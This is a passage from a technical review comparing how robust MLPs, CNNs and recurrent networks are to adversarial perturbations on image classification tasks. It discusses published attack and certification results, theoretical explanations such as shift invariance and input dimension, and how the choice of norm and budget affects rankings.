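| Logistic regression, MNIST | 30.7 | 18.3 ± 11.3 |
| CNN, MNIST | 27.5 | 23.0 ± 9.4 |
| Large CNN, colour photographs | 118.4 | 1.9 ± 2.0 |

The means are misleading, because a nearly invisible distortion cannot shift a photograph by 118 grey levels. They almost certainly include each dataset's average brightness (about 33 for MNIST), which the preprocessing subtracted. The standard deviations are unaffected and correspond to L2 lengths of about 2.0 for logistic regression and 2.5 for the CNN. If the ± figures are the spread across the 125 images, the difference of 4.7 grey levels has a standard error of about 1.3, so it's unlikely to come from the choice of images. By this measure, the deep CNN was more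 robust than logistic regression.

Bečková's doctoral thesis gives a more direct comparison. To study how adversarial examples travel through the hidden layers, she attacked an MLP and a CNN on MNIST in four norms. The MLP had two hidden layers of 128 units. The CNN had two convolutional layers with 16 filters each, plus pooling, and both networks used ReLU. The first row of the table gives the number of changed pixels. The attack for that row repeatedly altered the pixel with the steepest gradient, trying different values for it, until the predicted label changed.

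| Attack | Average size, MLP | Average size, CNN | CNN compared with MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest pixels, number changed | 10.42 | 13.14 | +26% |
| EAD, L1 | 8.28 | 7.82 | −6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 1.13 | 1.38 | +22% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 0.11 | 0.12 | +9% |

The CNN needed larger perturbations in three of the four rows. The PGD row is the weakest evidence, because rounding alone means the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 19%. PGD also doesn't search for the smallest perturbation. Bečková ran it at fixed budgets from 0.01 to 0.15, so images that needed more than 0.15 were left out of the average, which probably understates the more robust network's lead. The table compares one MLP with one CNN, and a different seed could easily change a difference of 6% or 9%.

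The distance measurements suggest that small CNNs of this type are usually somewhat harder to fool than MLPs on digits. The size of the advantage is much less certain, since the CNN's L2 distance was 1.8 times the MLP's in the DeepFool experiment but only 1.2 times in Bečková's.

### Does a simpler classifier rely on safer clues?

Tabacof and Valle's abstract and the 2025 comparison both suggest that simple models may be safer. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) argue instead that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task.

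Their example is a set of square images, each containing one line. The line is vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Every pixel of the first class is also slightly brighter, by a small amount $a$, and every pixel of the second class is darker by the same amount. With $d$ pixels, this linear classifier makes no mistakes:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i-1 .$$

A classifier that adds up the pixels measures only total brightness and ignores the direction of the line. Lowering every pixel by $a$ takes an image of the first class to the boundary. This change has an L2 length of $a\sqrt d$, which is 0.14 for a 28 by 28 image with $a=0.005$. Turning the vertical line into a horizontal one means changing 54 pixels by 1 each, a length of 7.3. A classifier that recognised the direction could therefore be far more robust, although both classifiers can have perfect clean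 accuracy.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on this task is more robust than the one above. A quadratic classifier can be more robust because it can compare pairs of pixels and so detect the line's direction. In their demonstration with four pixels, the smallest change that fooled the linear classifier was hardly visible, while fooling the quadratic one required changing the line itself.

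This is a good reason not to assume that simplicity protects a classifier, but it is no basis for ranking MLPs against CNNs, because both are flexible enough to detect a line. The theory also mostly gives upper limits on robustness for two-class problems, and a higher limit for flexible classifiers doesn't guarantee that training will find a robust one. A network may still learn the brightness clue if that reduces the loss more easily.

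### Shift invariance

Some CNNs can hardly avoid relying on such clues. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) attribute this to shift invariance, meaning that moving an image sideways or up and down never changes the label the network assigns. They use circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

Sharing filter weights doesn't by itself make a network insensitive to where objects appear, because a filter's output map moves with the image and a fully connected layer on top can still use their position. Global average pooling removes that information by replacing each map with its average.

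For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $x^s$ be the image after a shift $s$. Averaged over all $d$ shifts, the score is

$$\frac1d\sum_s w\cdot x^s=\frac1d\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

If every shifted copy of an image must fall on the same side of the boundary, the average of those copies must fall there too. This average depends only on the image's total brightness, so such a classifier can separate the classes only by brightness.

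Singla and colleagues illustrate this with two images on a grey background of 0, one with a white dot of value 1 and the other with a black dot of value −1. The shift-invariant classifier has to separate the images by their pixel totals, 1 and −1, so it puts the boundary at zero. Lowering every pixel of the white-dot image by $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of pixels, reaches that boundary. The L2 length of this change is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 for a 28 by 28 image. For a classifier that can use the dot's own pixel value, the dot has to fade completely to reach the boundary, which is a change of length 1.

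Idealised, infinitely wide networks provably behave in the same way. A fully connected network with one hidden layer compares the image with the dot, while a convolutional network with global average pooling compares total brightness. Real trained networks, attacked with DDN, gave distances close to both predictions.

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are a harder test, because total brightness is far from enough to classify their images. Singla and colleagues used both datasets to compare MLPs of one to three hidden layers with CNNs that had one convolutional layer, circular padding and global average pooling. They trained all the networks for 20 epochs with the same settings, and clean accuracies were similar. They then attacked the networks with PGD in L2 and L-infinity, using ten steps of $\varepsilon/5$, which add up to $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed perturbation region. The MLPs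 were more robust on both datasets, especially at large budgets.

Another of their experiments changes an MLP into a CNN by degrees. All its networks have 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels. Without padding, a filter that size fits the image in only one position, so the network is simply an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. Circular padding lets the same filters slide further and further. The table shows how often a network trained on MNIST kept its label after a random shift:

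| Padding | Labels unchanged by a shift |
|---|---|
| 0 (an MLP) | 18.06% |
| 8 | 15.13% |
| 16 | 29.83% |
| 20 | 38.40% |
| 24 | 71.45% |
| 28 | 97.80% |

The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD. This is better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated designs, since the networks all use the same number and size of filters. But invariance increases together with the number of positions averaged over, so the results can't separate their effects. Singla and colleagues used only PGD from a single random start here, without a gradient-free attack to rule out gradient masking in the MLPs.

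The pattern was similar on larger tasks. On images of house numbers, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than MLPs but lower accuracy under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, Singla and colleagues compared several ResNets with AlexNet, an older CNN that ends in fully connected layers, and with an MLP trained to have sparse weights. When an image was shifted, the ResNets gave it the same label more than 75% of the time, compared with 34.79% for AlexNet and 29.18% for the MLP. AlexNet and the MLP were less accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell much more slowly as the attack grew stronger. These networks differ in many other ways, so shift invariance may not be the cause.

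Singla and colleagues supply the best counterexample to their own title. They built two artificial datasets from signals of 2,000 numbers, with $n$ signals in each class. In the first dataset the signals pointed in random directions at right angles to one another. The second used sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The table gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example:

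| Signals and network | 50 per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals, MLP | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals, CNN | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, MLP | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, CNN | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The CNN was less robust than the fully connected network on the random signals and more robust on the waves. Each shift of a random signal gives a new direction, so a shift-invariant classifier has to fit many more directions. A shifted wave is only a mixture of the same sine and cosine. Shift invariance therefore seems to reduce robustness when the shifted copies bring the two classes closer together.

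A follow-up with MLPs suggests that the gap between the classes matters more than the number of directions. Singla and colleagues gave all signals of a class a shared component of strength $p$. Without this component, raising $n$ from 50 to 200 cut the average distance from 0.106 to 0.060. With $p=0.3$, the same increase cut it only from 0.181 to 0.170.

Kunhardt and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the shift-invariance explanation. At the end of MNIST training, their ResNet50 had the highest relative robustness to FGSM, followed by LeNet and then the MLP. ResNets are largely shift-invariant, so under this explanation ResNet50 should have done worse than LeNet. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, where Singla and colleagues' MLP had beaten ResNets. Neither result refutes the other, because FGSM is a weak attack and the two teams trained quite different MLPs.

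The explanation also doesn't support a strong prediction about the usual small CNN. A LeNet ends in fully connected layers, and Singla and colleagues note that these make such designs much less shift-invariant. Their results are therefore compatible with the distance measurements, in which LeNet-style networks did better than MLPs. Replacing LeNet's dense layers with global average pooling, perhaps to match an MLP's parameter count, may produce a CNN that is less robust than the MLP.

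### Image size and gradient size

Larger images give an attacker more pixels to work with. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* explains the effect through a single unit connected to $d$ pixels. Standard initialisation gives each weight a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, so that the unit's output doesn't grow with the image. Under FGSM, the changes from all $d$ pixels then add up to about

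$$\varepsilon\times d\times\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

The weights shrink as the image grows, but not fast enough to offset the increase in pixels. The change is 28 times the budget for a 28 by 28 image and 224 times the budget, eight times as much, for a 224 by 224 image, the size VGG11 used in the 2025 comparison.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* also tests this on trained CNNs. The team enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. At each size, they trained CNNs with equal parameter counts and very similar structures. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the L1 norm of the gradient grew with $\sqrt d$ and the networks became more vulnerable. Strong enough training on PGD images removed the dependence on size but lowered accuracy somewhat.

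Where the digit is enlarged matters for a comparison on MNIST. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) distinguishes the dimension of the input from the dimension of the space in which the attacker may change it. If the program enlarges the digit before attacking, the attacker controls 50,176 pixels. If the model does the enlarging, the attacker controls only the original 784 pixels, and changing one changes all 64 of its copies in the enlarged image.

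At initialisation, the second arrangement, enlarging the image inside the model, removes the whole disadvantage. The 64 weights in a block have random signs and a typical size of 1/224, so their sum is typically $\sqrt{64}/224=1/28$. Over 784 pixels, the changes add up to 28 times the budget, the same as in a network built for small images. After training, neighbouring weights may well have the same sign more often. If all 64 in every block did, the changes would again add up to 224 times the budget. Enlarging inside the model is therefore fairer, but it may not make the networks fully comparable.

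A difference in robustness between an MLP and a LeNet might come from the size of their gradients after training, but it cannot come from input size if both receive 784 pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports an almost one-to-one relation between average gradient size and vulnerability among CNNs of the same design that had different kinds and amounts of robust training.

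That relation may not hold between designs. A network can have large gradients simply because its logits are large. Bečková computed the average absolute gradient per pixel in her sigmoid networks (for the grey images, the L1 norm divided by 784). She expected it to correlate with the success of the attacks, but it did not. Some of those networks probably masked their gradients, so the result casts more doubt on the measure than on the theory. A comparison of families should report the gaps between logits along with the gradients.

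### Pooling

Shree and colleagues suggest that max pooling makes CNNs fragile because the filters pick up distorted features, and repeated pooling accumulates the distortions and carries them to the top of the network. They didn't test this by removing the pooling. Their results also suggest the opposite, since the CNN with eight convolutions had the most pooling and kept the highest accuracy of the four CNNs at every budget up to 10. There may be no large gap between MLPs and CNNs for pooling to explain, given the signs that the attack on their MLPs failed.

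Average pooling has a clearer effect on the gradient. Suppose a gradient $e$ comes back to the average of a 2 by 2 block. Each of the four inputs receives $e/4$, so the L2 norm of the gradient becomes

$$\sqrt{4\left(\frac{e}{4}\right)^2}=\frac{e}{2}.$$

Max pooling sends all of $e$ to the largest input and leaves the norm unchanged. Two layers of average pooling would cut the gradient to a quarter of its size if nothing else in the network compensated. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* also finds that average pooling dampens gradients compared with strided layers, which shrink the image by moving the filter several pixels at a time.

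A smaller gradient doesn't necessarily mean a more distant boundary. Averaging also shrinks the forward signal. If the four values vary independently, their average varies half as much. The gaps between the logits can then shrink along with the gradient, leaving the distance to the boundary about the same. Training can also enlarge the later weights, which undoes the reduction in both the gaps and the gradient.

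Global average pooling also adds the problem of shift invariance. Averaging a 28 by 28 map divides the L2 norm of the gradient passed back through it by 28, yet Singla and colleagues' CNNs with this kind of pooling were less robust than their MLPs. A fair test of pooling would be to train the same CNN with max pooling, average pooling and strided convolutions, keep the fully connected layers on top in every version, and compare the distances over several seeds.

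## Measured results: recurrent networks

The comparisons of MLPs and CNNs above do not include recurrent networks, and the main experiments on recurrent networks omit MLPs and CNNs. Ranking all three under FGM, DeepFool and PGD therefore requires combining results from studies that used different networks, attacks and budgets.

### A small network attacked row by row

Deka and colleagues trained a plain recurrent network with 56 hidden units on 55,000 MNIST digits, feeding it one row at a time. It labelled 96% of the test images correctly with only 5,330 parameters, about a twentieth of the number in an MLP with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. They then attacked the 10,000 test images, limiting the change to each pixel:

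| Budget (L-infinity) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 61.34% |
| 0.1 | 29.76% |
| 0.2 | 12.83% |
| 0.3 | 10.29% |

The paper proposes three attacks but reports only one accuracy per budget, without naming the attack used. That attack probably missed many adversarial examples at the larger budgets, because the accuracy levels off near 10%, about what guessing would give. A strong white-box attack usually pushes an ordinarily trained network well below that, as PGD did with the CNN of Hummel and colleagues.

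One way to compare this network with others is to find the budget at which accuracy drops to 50%, drawing straight lines between the published points:

| Network | Attack | Budget at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Deka and colleagues | Row by row | 0.07 |
| CNN, Croce and Hein | PGD, 100 restarts | 0.06 |
| CNN, Hummel and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 0.13 |

The two CNNs differ from each other far more than the recurrent network differs from the weaker CNN. The MLP in the 2015 DeepFool experiment had an average L-infinity distance of about 0.04, which would put it below all three, but an average distance is a different measure and the figure comes from a single network. A stronger attack would probably also lower the recurrent network's figure. These results are compatible with recurrent networks being more robust than MLPs, less robust than CNNs, or no different from either.

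### What the attacker loses by not seeing ahead

The attack is designed for signals that arrive in real time, such as speech. The attacker runs two copies of the network, one on the original rows and one on the altered rows, and tries to drive their hidden states apart. If $e_t$ is the current difference between the states, the simplest version changes row $t$ by

$$\delta_t=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W^{\top}D_t\,e_t\big),$$

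where $W$ holds the input weights and $D_t$ the slopes of tanh. While the two states are identical, $e_t$ is zero and the formula gives no direction, so something else has to separate them first. The attacker can avoid this by tracking the network's confidence in the correct class instead of the distance between states. The other two attacks allow for the way the slopes change over the course of the step, which takes more computation.

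This attacker knows all the weights but must finish altering each row before seeing the next. An attacker who sees the whole image can produce every altered image that the row-by-row attacker can, and many others, so their best attack is at least as damaging.

The restriction can make the attacker change a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose that the score of a wrong class is the sum of two state units, A and B, and that brightening one pixel raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.6. The score at that row rises by 0.4, so the attacker brightens the pixel. But if the remaining rows shrink the change in A to a tenth and preserve the change in B, the final score changes by $0.1-0.6=-0.5$, and the attacker should have darkened the pixel. FGM and PGD avoid this mistake because their gradients pass back through all the later rows.

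The handicap can be small. Deka and colleagues also trained a recurrent network with two hidden units to sort sine waves by their period. On one wave, they compared the row-by-row method with an attack that used the whole signal to compute its changes. The two attacks switched direction at about the same moments, and both made the network misclassify the wave with over 94% confidence. But one signal and a two-unit network are weak evidence about digits. Running PGD on the 56-unit MNIST network would measure the handicap directly.

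### Stable weights and robust weights

Sengupta and Friston (2018), in *How Robust are Deep Neural Networks?*, report a conflict between stability and robustness in recurrent networks. They perturbed the weights rather than the images. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on three tasks: adding two numbers, classifying film reviews, and reading MNIST digits row by row.

They call a network stable if repeated multiplication by its recurrent weight matrix doesn't blow up, which requires every eigenvalue of the matrix to have a size below 1. They call it robust if the eigenvalues barely move when the weights change slightly. A matrix can have the first property without the second:

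$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the matrix is stable. Replacing the zero with 0.05 moves the eigenvalues to about 1.21 and $-0.21$, which makes the matrix unstable. Matrices like this one are non-normal, and the team found that training often produced them.

They then divided the recurrent weights by an estimate of the matrix's largest stretching factor, which brought the eigenvalues back inside the stable range. The networks became more stable but less robust, because small changes to the weights now altered the eigenvalues more noticeably. Some of that loss may be an effect of scale. Dividing a matrix by 3, for example, makes a weight change of 0.01 three times as large relative to the weights.

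The MNIST part of the study is weak because its networks classified digits too poorly for their weights to be good evidence about an accurate network. The LSTM failed to train from three different random starts, and the GRU reached only 19% to 22% accuracy. A learning rate of 0.000001 is a likely reason. Sengupta and Friston report that starting from an identity matrix raised accuracy above 92%, but they kept random starts for their analysis.

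An evasion attacker can change the pixels but not the weights. The same normalisation should if anything help against pixel changes, because a recurrent matrix that never stretches its input can't amplify a disturbance in the hidden state. With the non-normal matrix above, a disturbance of 0.01 in the second state unit becomes 0.1 in the first after one update, before it eventually dies away. An attacker who alters the last few rows of the image could exploit that temporary growth. Sengupta and Friston mention such growth but didn't attack any images, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

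### How a proof passes through a recurrent step

Where attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, certification proves a lower one. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended a method for feed-forward networks to plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. For a plain network it works as follows:

1. From the pixel budget, compute the lowest and highest value that each hidden unit's input can take at the first step.
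2. Over that range, replace tanh with two straight lines, one that never lies below the curve and one that never lies above it.
3. Use the resulting ranges for the hidden state to compute the ranges at the next step, and continue to the last one.
4. Work backwards from the logits, substituting the lines at each step, until every logit lies between two linear functions of the pixels.
5. Find the worst values of those functions within the budget, using the same dual norms as FGM. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, the label is safe.

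A search then finds the largest budget for which the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the image may still be robust, because the straight lines allow hidden states that the network cannot reach.

In a recurrent network this error accumulates. Consider a network with one ReLU unit, whose first input $v$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and whose later steps simply apply ReLU to the previous state. The first step turns negative values into zero and the later steps change nothing. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, use a standard pair of lines for a ReLU whose input crosses zero. For this unit they give

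$$\frac{v}{2}\;\le\;h_1\;\le\;\frac{v+1}{2}.$$

According to the lower line, $h_1$ could be as low as $-0.5$, which is impossible for a ReLU. The verifier therefore treats the second step as another crossing of zero and adds more slack. After $t$ steps, the bounds are

$$\frac{v}{t+1}\;\le\;h_t\;\le\;\frac{v+t}{t+1},$$

and the gap between them is $t/(t+1)$. It grows from 0.5 after one step to 0.88 after seven and 0.97 after 28, although the true state hasn't changed since the first step.

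Lin and Hong reduce the slack by splitting a unit's range in two and verifying each half separately. If the verifier splits the toy network's first step at zero, the state is exactly $v$ in one half and exactly 0 in the other, which removes the gap at that step and every later one. Splitting early steps therefore tends to reduce the slack most. Real networks have many units whose ranges cross zero, and each split can double the number of cases, so the method estimates which units affect the result most and splits only a few of them.

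LSTMs are harder to bound because they multiply gates together. The new state includes terms such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, which form a curved surface, so the verifier needs planes above and below it instead of lines. Ko and colleagues search for these planes by gradient descent. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) fits each plane to sampled points on the surface, then shifts it until it lies entirely on one side of the surface. In the paper's worked example of a single LSTM step, this shows only that the correct output exceeds the other by at least $-0.11$, which doesn't rule out the other being larger. The paper then combines several planes for each product and adjusts the mixture to suit the image, which proves that the correct output is always larger.

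Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, instead choose the upper and lower planes together. Their verifier, DeepPrism, searches for the pair that encloses the surface in the smallest block, measured by a combination of volume and surface area.

### Certified figures, and what they measure

Ko and colleagues cut MNIST digits into 4, 7 or 14 strips, so that each step receives several rows at once. For each network they computed the average certified L-infinity budget and the average size of the perturbations that an adapted Carlini–Wagner attack found. These are the results with 32 hidden units:

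| Network | Steps | Certified | Found by attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 13 |
| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

The true smallest perturbation lies in the very wide range between the two columns. As the number of steps rises from 4 to 14, the certified budget falls by more than half, but the attack doesn't find smaller perturbations. An estimate from sampled gradients, which carries no guarantee, doesn't fall either. So most of the decline probably comes from looser proofs rather than more fragile networks, unless longer sequences also weaken the attack and the gradient estimate.

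The values in the attack column are probably too high. An average of 0.25 is far above 0.07, the budget at which a restricted attacker had already halved the accuracy of Deka and colleagues' network, though the networks differ.

The table doesn't establish whether LSTMs or plain recurrent networks are more robust. With four steps and 32 units the LSTM has the larger certified budget, but with 128 units the plain network leads by 0.0243 to 0.0218. The verifier uses lines to bound the plain network and planes to bound the LSTM, so either lead could come from the tightness of the bounds.

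Ko and colleagues give each step, and so each strip of the image, its own L2 budget. The plain network with four steps and 32 units has an average L2 certificate of 0.203 per step. For comparison with an MLP or a CNN under a whole-image L2 budget, the guaranteed figure is also 0.203, because an attacker could put a larger change entirely in one strip and exceed that strip's limit. Using the full budget in every strip would change the whole image by $0.203\times\sqrt4=0.405$, but the certificate doesn't cover every change of that size. This problem doesn't arise in L-infinity, because a limit on every pixel in each strip is the same as a limit on every pixel in the image.

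DeepPrism proves robustness for considerably more images than earlier verifiers. Lin and colleagues used 100 MNIST test images and an L-infinity budget of 0.012 at every step. The table gives the share of images proved robust for one-layer LSTMs. Prover is the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, and RNN-Guard is a method from 2023.

| Steps and hidden units | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
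| 4 steps, 32 units | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 steps, 128 units | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 steps, 32 units | 7% | 14% | 53% |

Each row describes one trained network, so its true robust accuracy is the same in all three columns. A certified accuracy of 40% for this LSTM and 83% for some CNN would therefore have been very weak evidence that the CNN was more robust, because a better verifier raises the LSTM's figure to 83%.

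The 30-point drop under DeepPrism from four steps to seven is harder to interpret because the two figures come from different networks, and the certified accuracy of Le and Cao's CNNs had a standard deviation of almost 30 points between seeds. Certified accuracy falls quickly at larger budgets. At 0.020, a slower version of DeepPrism that divides each region into 16 rectangles certifies 23% of the images for the four-step LSTM and 3% for the seven-step one.

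Lin and Hong used separate L2 budgets for each step and raised them from 0.005 to 0.1 in increments of 0.001. When the ordinary proof first failed on an image, they tried again with splitting. The results below add up four MNIST LSTMs with 4 to 32 hidden units, each tested on 50 images:

| Steps | Ordinary proof failed | Splitting recovered the proof | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 of 200 | 70 | 55% |
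| 2 | 176 of 200 | 112 | 64% |
| 4 | 200 of 200 | 89 | 45% |
| 7 | 200 of 200 | 42 | 21% |

With a single step, the LSTM receives the whole digit at once and effectively has no recurrence. The ordinary proof then held up to 0.1 in 73 of the 200 cases. With four or more steps, it always failed before reaching 0.1, partly because the separate budgets allow a larger total change when there are more steps, and partly because slack accumulates.

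A recovered proof is a modest gain, because it shows only that splitting succeeded at the one budget where the ordinary method had just failed, which may be 0.001 above the last budget where it worked. Lin and Hong certify that the predicted label stays the same, whether or not it was correct, so the figures aren't robust accuracies.

None of these LSTMs processes a digit as the usual sequence of 28 rows. Computing time is one obstacle to doing so. On 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 images for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14. Cutting the image into fewer strips makes certification feasible, but it also makes the network more like an MLP.

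### Why recurrence might help or hurt

A short calculation shows how strongly the repeated use of one matrix can compound a disturbance. Let $s$ be the largest factor by which the recurrent matrix $U$ can stretch a vector, and suppose the attacker changes each row by an L2 length of $\rho$. Since tanh never stretches anything, the final state can move by at most

$$\|W\|\,\rho\,\big(1+s+s^2+\dots+s^{27}\big).$$

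The sum in brackets is 9.5 for $s=0.9$, 28 for $s=1$ and 134 for $s=1.1$. An MLP doesn't reuse any matrix 27 times, so a slight change in one layer's weights can't change this kind of bound as much.

This only limits how far the state can move. Deka and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the altered state must keep moving away from the original. For a plain tanh network, their condition on each unit $i$ is equivalent to

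$$\cosh^2(z_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}|U_{ij}|<U_{ii},$$

where $z_i$ is the input to the unit. The unit's weight on itself has to outweigh its connections to the others and the flattening of tanh. They ask for this to hold at every possible state, which no network can achieve. Some possible states bring the size of $z_i$ up to at least $U_{ii}$, and $\cosh^2(u)$ is greater than $u$ for every $u$. The condition could still hold along the path of one particular image, but even then, states that move apart don't necessarily produce different labels.

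Saturation makes the network less sensitive to small changes. A tanh unit with an input of 3 outputs 0.995, and lowering the input by 1 reduces the output by only 0.03. Lowering it by 3 reduces the output to zero, although the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.03. Saturation therefore protects the network at small budgets but not at larger ones, where a gradient attack may not detect this loss of protection. This is a milder form of the masking that vanishing gradients can cause, and it would make a recurrent network look more robust at middle budgets than it is.

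LSTM gates preserve information from early rows better, but an attacker can also target them. A forget gate with an input of 3 keeps 95% of the stored value at each step, so 27% of what the top row stored remains after 27 updates. If the gate's weights on the 28 pixels of a row average 0.5 in absolute value, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can lower the gate's input by up to 1.4, provided clipping doesn't interfere. The gate then keeps only 83% at each step, and if this happens at every later row, the share remaining falls from 27% to 0.7%. The attacker would have removed most of the stored information about the top row without changing that row. Clipping makes this harder on the black parts of the image, and trained gates may have much smaller weights, so only an experiment could show whether such attacks occur in practice.

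The network could also be harder to attack if the top rows hardly affect the scores, because changing them would gain the attacker little and fewer useful pixels would remain. But a network that labels 96% of digits correctly can't be ignoring much of the image, since the upper half often distinguishes one digit from another. The network may then depend heavily on a few pixels in the early rows whose effect still reaches the scores.

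Ko and colleagues measured each step's influence by certifying changes to that step alone, using a version of MNIST that records pen movements. Later points generally tolerated larger changes than earlier ones, the reverse of what fading memory would suggest. The data format explains much of this. Each point records the displacement from the previous one, so changing an early point shifts the rest of the stroke, whereas changing one row of pixels leaves the other rows unchanged.

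Reversing the reading order would be a more direct test on images. An experimenter could train one set of recurrent networks to read the rows from top to bottom and another to read them from bottom to top, with several seeds each, and attack both with the same PGD settings. Reordering the rows would not affect an MLP, so any consistent difference between the two sets would come from the reading order.

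### State space models

State space models are a newer kind of recurrent network. In their basic form, the state follows

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,x_t,$$

with no tanh inside the loop; the nonlinear functions come between layers. A change to row $t$ therefore reaches the last state of that layer as exactly $A^{28-t}B\,\delta_t$, whatever the other rows contain. Saturation can't hide it from the gradient. A verifier also needs no straight-line approximations within the loop, so slack would build up from layer to layer but not from row to row.

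State space models still compound the effect of a repeated matrix, and non-normal matrices can still cause temporary growth. Some later versions let the input control how much of the state is kept at each step, which brings back products like those in an LSTM and the possibility of attacking the network's memory. None of the attack and certification studies above includes a state space model, so their figures for tanh networks and LSTMs can't be used to rank one.

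## How norm and strength change the ranking

The results above for MLPs, CNNs and recurrent networks come from tests with different norms and perturbation budgets. Changing either the norm or the budget can reverse a ranking, even if every attack finds the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

### A tie in L2 and a reversal on either side

Take two linear classifiers with four inputs and weights $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(2,0,0,0)$. Both give an image a score of 1, and the label changes when the score reaches zero. The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights:

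| Weights | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1,1)$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $(2,0,0,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To fool the first classifier, an attacker can lower all four inputs by 0.25 each or a single input by 1. To fool the second, the attacker must lower the first input by 0.5, and changing the others has no effect. The attacker can therefore fool only the first classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and only the second with an L1 budget of 0.7. The two are equally robust in L2, where fooling either one takes a perturbation of at least 0.5.

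The gap grows with the number of inputs. Suppose one classifier of 784-pixel images has weights that are all 1, and another has a single nonzero weight of 28. If both give an image a score of 28, its L2 distance to the decision boundary is 1 for both. The L-infinity distance is 0.036 for the first classifier and 1 for the second, and the L1 distances are 28 and 1. The second classifier is therefore more robust in L-infinity and the first in L1, each by a factor of 28.

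One hypothesis is that network families that spread their reliance over many pixels will rank higher in L1 tests, while those that rely on a few pixels will rank higher in L-infinity tests. An MLP might spread its reliance more than a CNN, because its gradient reaches nearly every pixel while a CNN's can be zero over black background. A recurrent network whose gradient fades in the early rows might rely mostly on the late ones.

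Dividing a network's L2 distance by its L-infinity distance gives a rough test of the hypothesis. For a linear classifier, this ratio is 1 if everything depends on one pixel and 28 if all 784 pixels matter equally. The 2015 DeepFool distances give about 25 for the MLP and 19 for LeNet, and those for the ordinarily trained CNN that Croce and Hein attacked give about 15. These figures fit the hypothesis, but they are averages from only three networks. Bečková's comparison is less clear. Fooling her CNN took a larger L2 change than fooling her MLP but a slightly smaller L1 change, as the hypothesis predicts. However, it also required changing more pixels, which the hypothesis does not predict. No comparable distances exist for recurrent networks.

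Tramèr and Boneh describe an artificial task on which no classifier can do well in both the L1 and L-infinity norms. One strong input usually equals the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Each of $d$ weak inputs is mostly noise, but its average is shifted by $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ towards the label. With $d=784$ and $\alpha=2$, the shift is 0.071, and a classifier that adds up the weak inputs is right about 98% of the time. Its average distance to the boundary is 56 in L1 but only 0.071 in L-infinity. A classifier that uses only the strong input has a distance of 1 in both norms.

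They prove that every classifier for this task averages at least 50% error, no better than guessing, across two attacks, one with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$ and one with an L1 budget of 2. Real digits may not have this structure, so the theorem doesn't rule out one model family being the most robust in every norm.

### Curves that cross

Changing the attack strength can reverse a ranking within a single norm. Suppose two models label the same four images correctly. Model A's distances are 0.02, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and model B's are all 0.1.

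| Budget | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% |

B leads at 0.05 and A leads at 0.15.

Plotting accuracy against the attack budget shows how classifiers compare across attack strengths. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such plots in place of accuracy at one budget. Their curves show the error rate, so they rise where an accuracy curve falls. Göpfert et al. distinguish these from margin curves, which count the images whose predicted label can change within the budget, whether or not that label was correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a perfect margin curve, so a ranking of classifiers should use the error curve.

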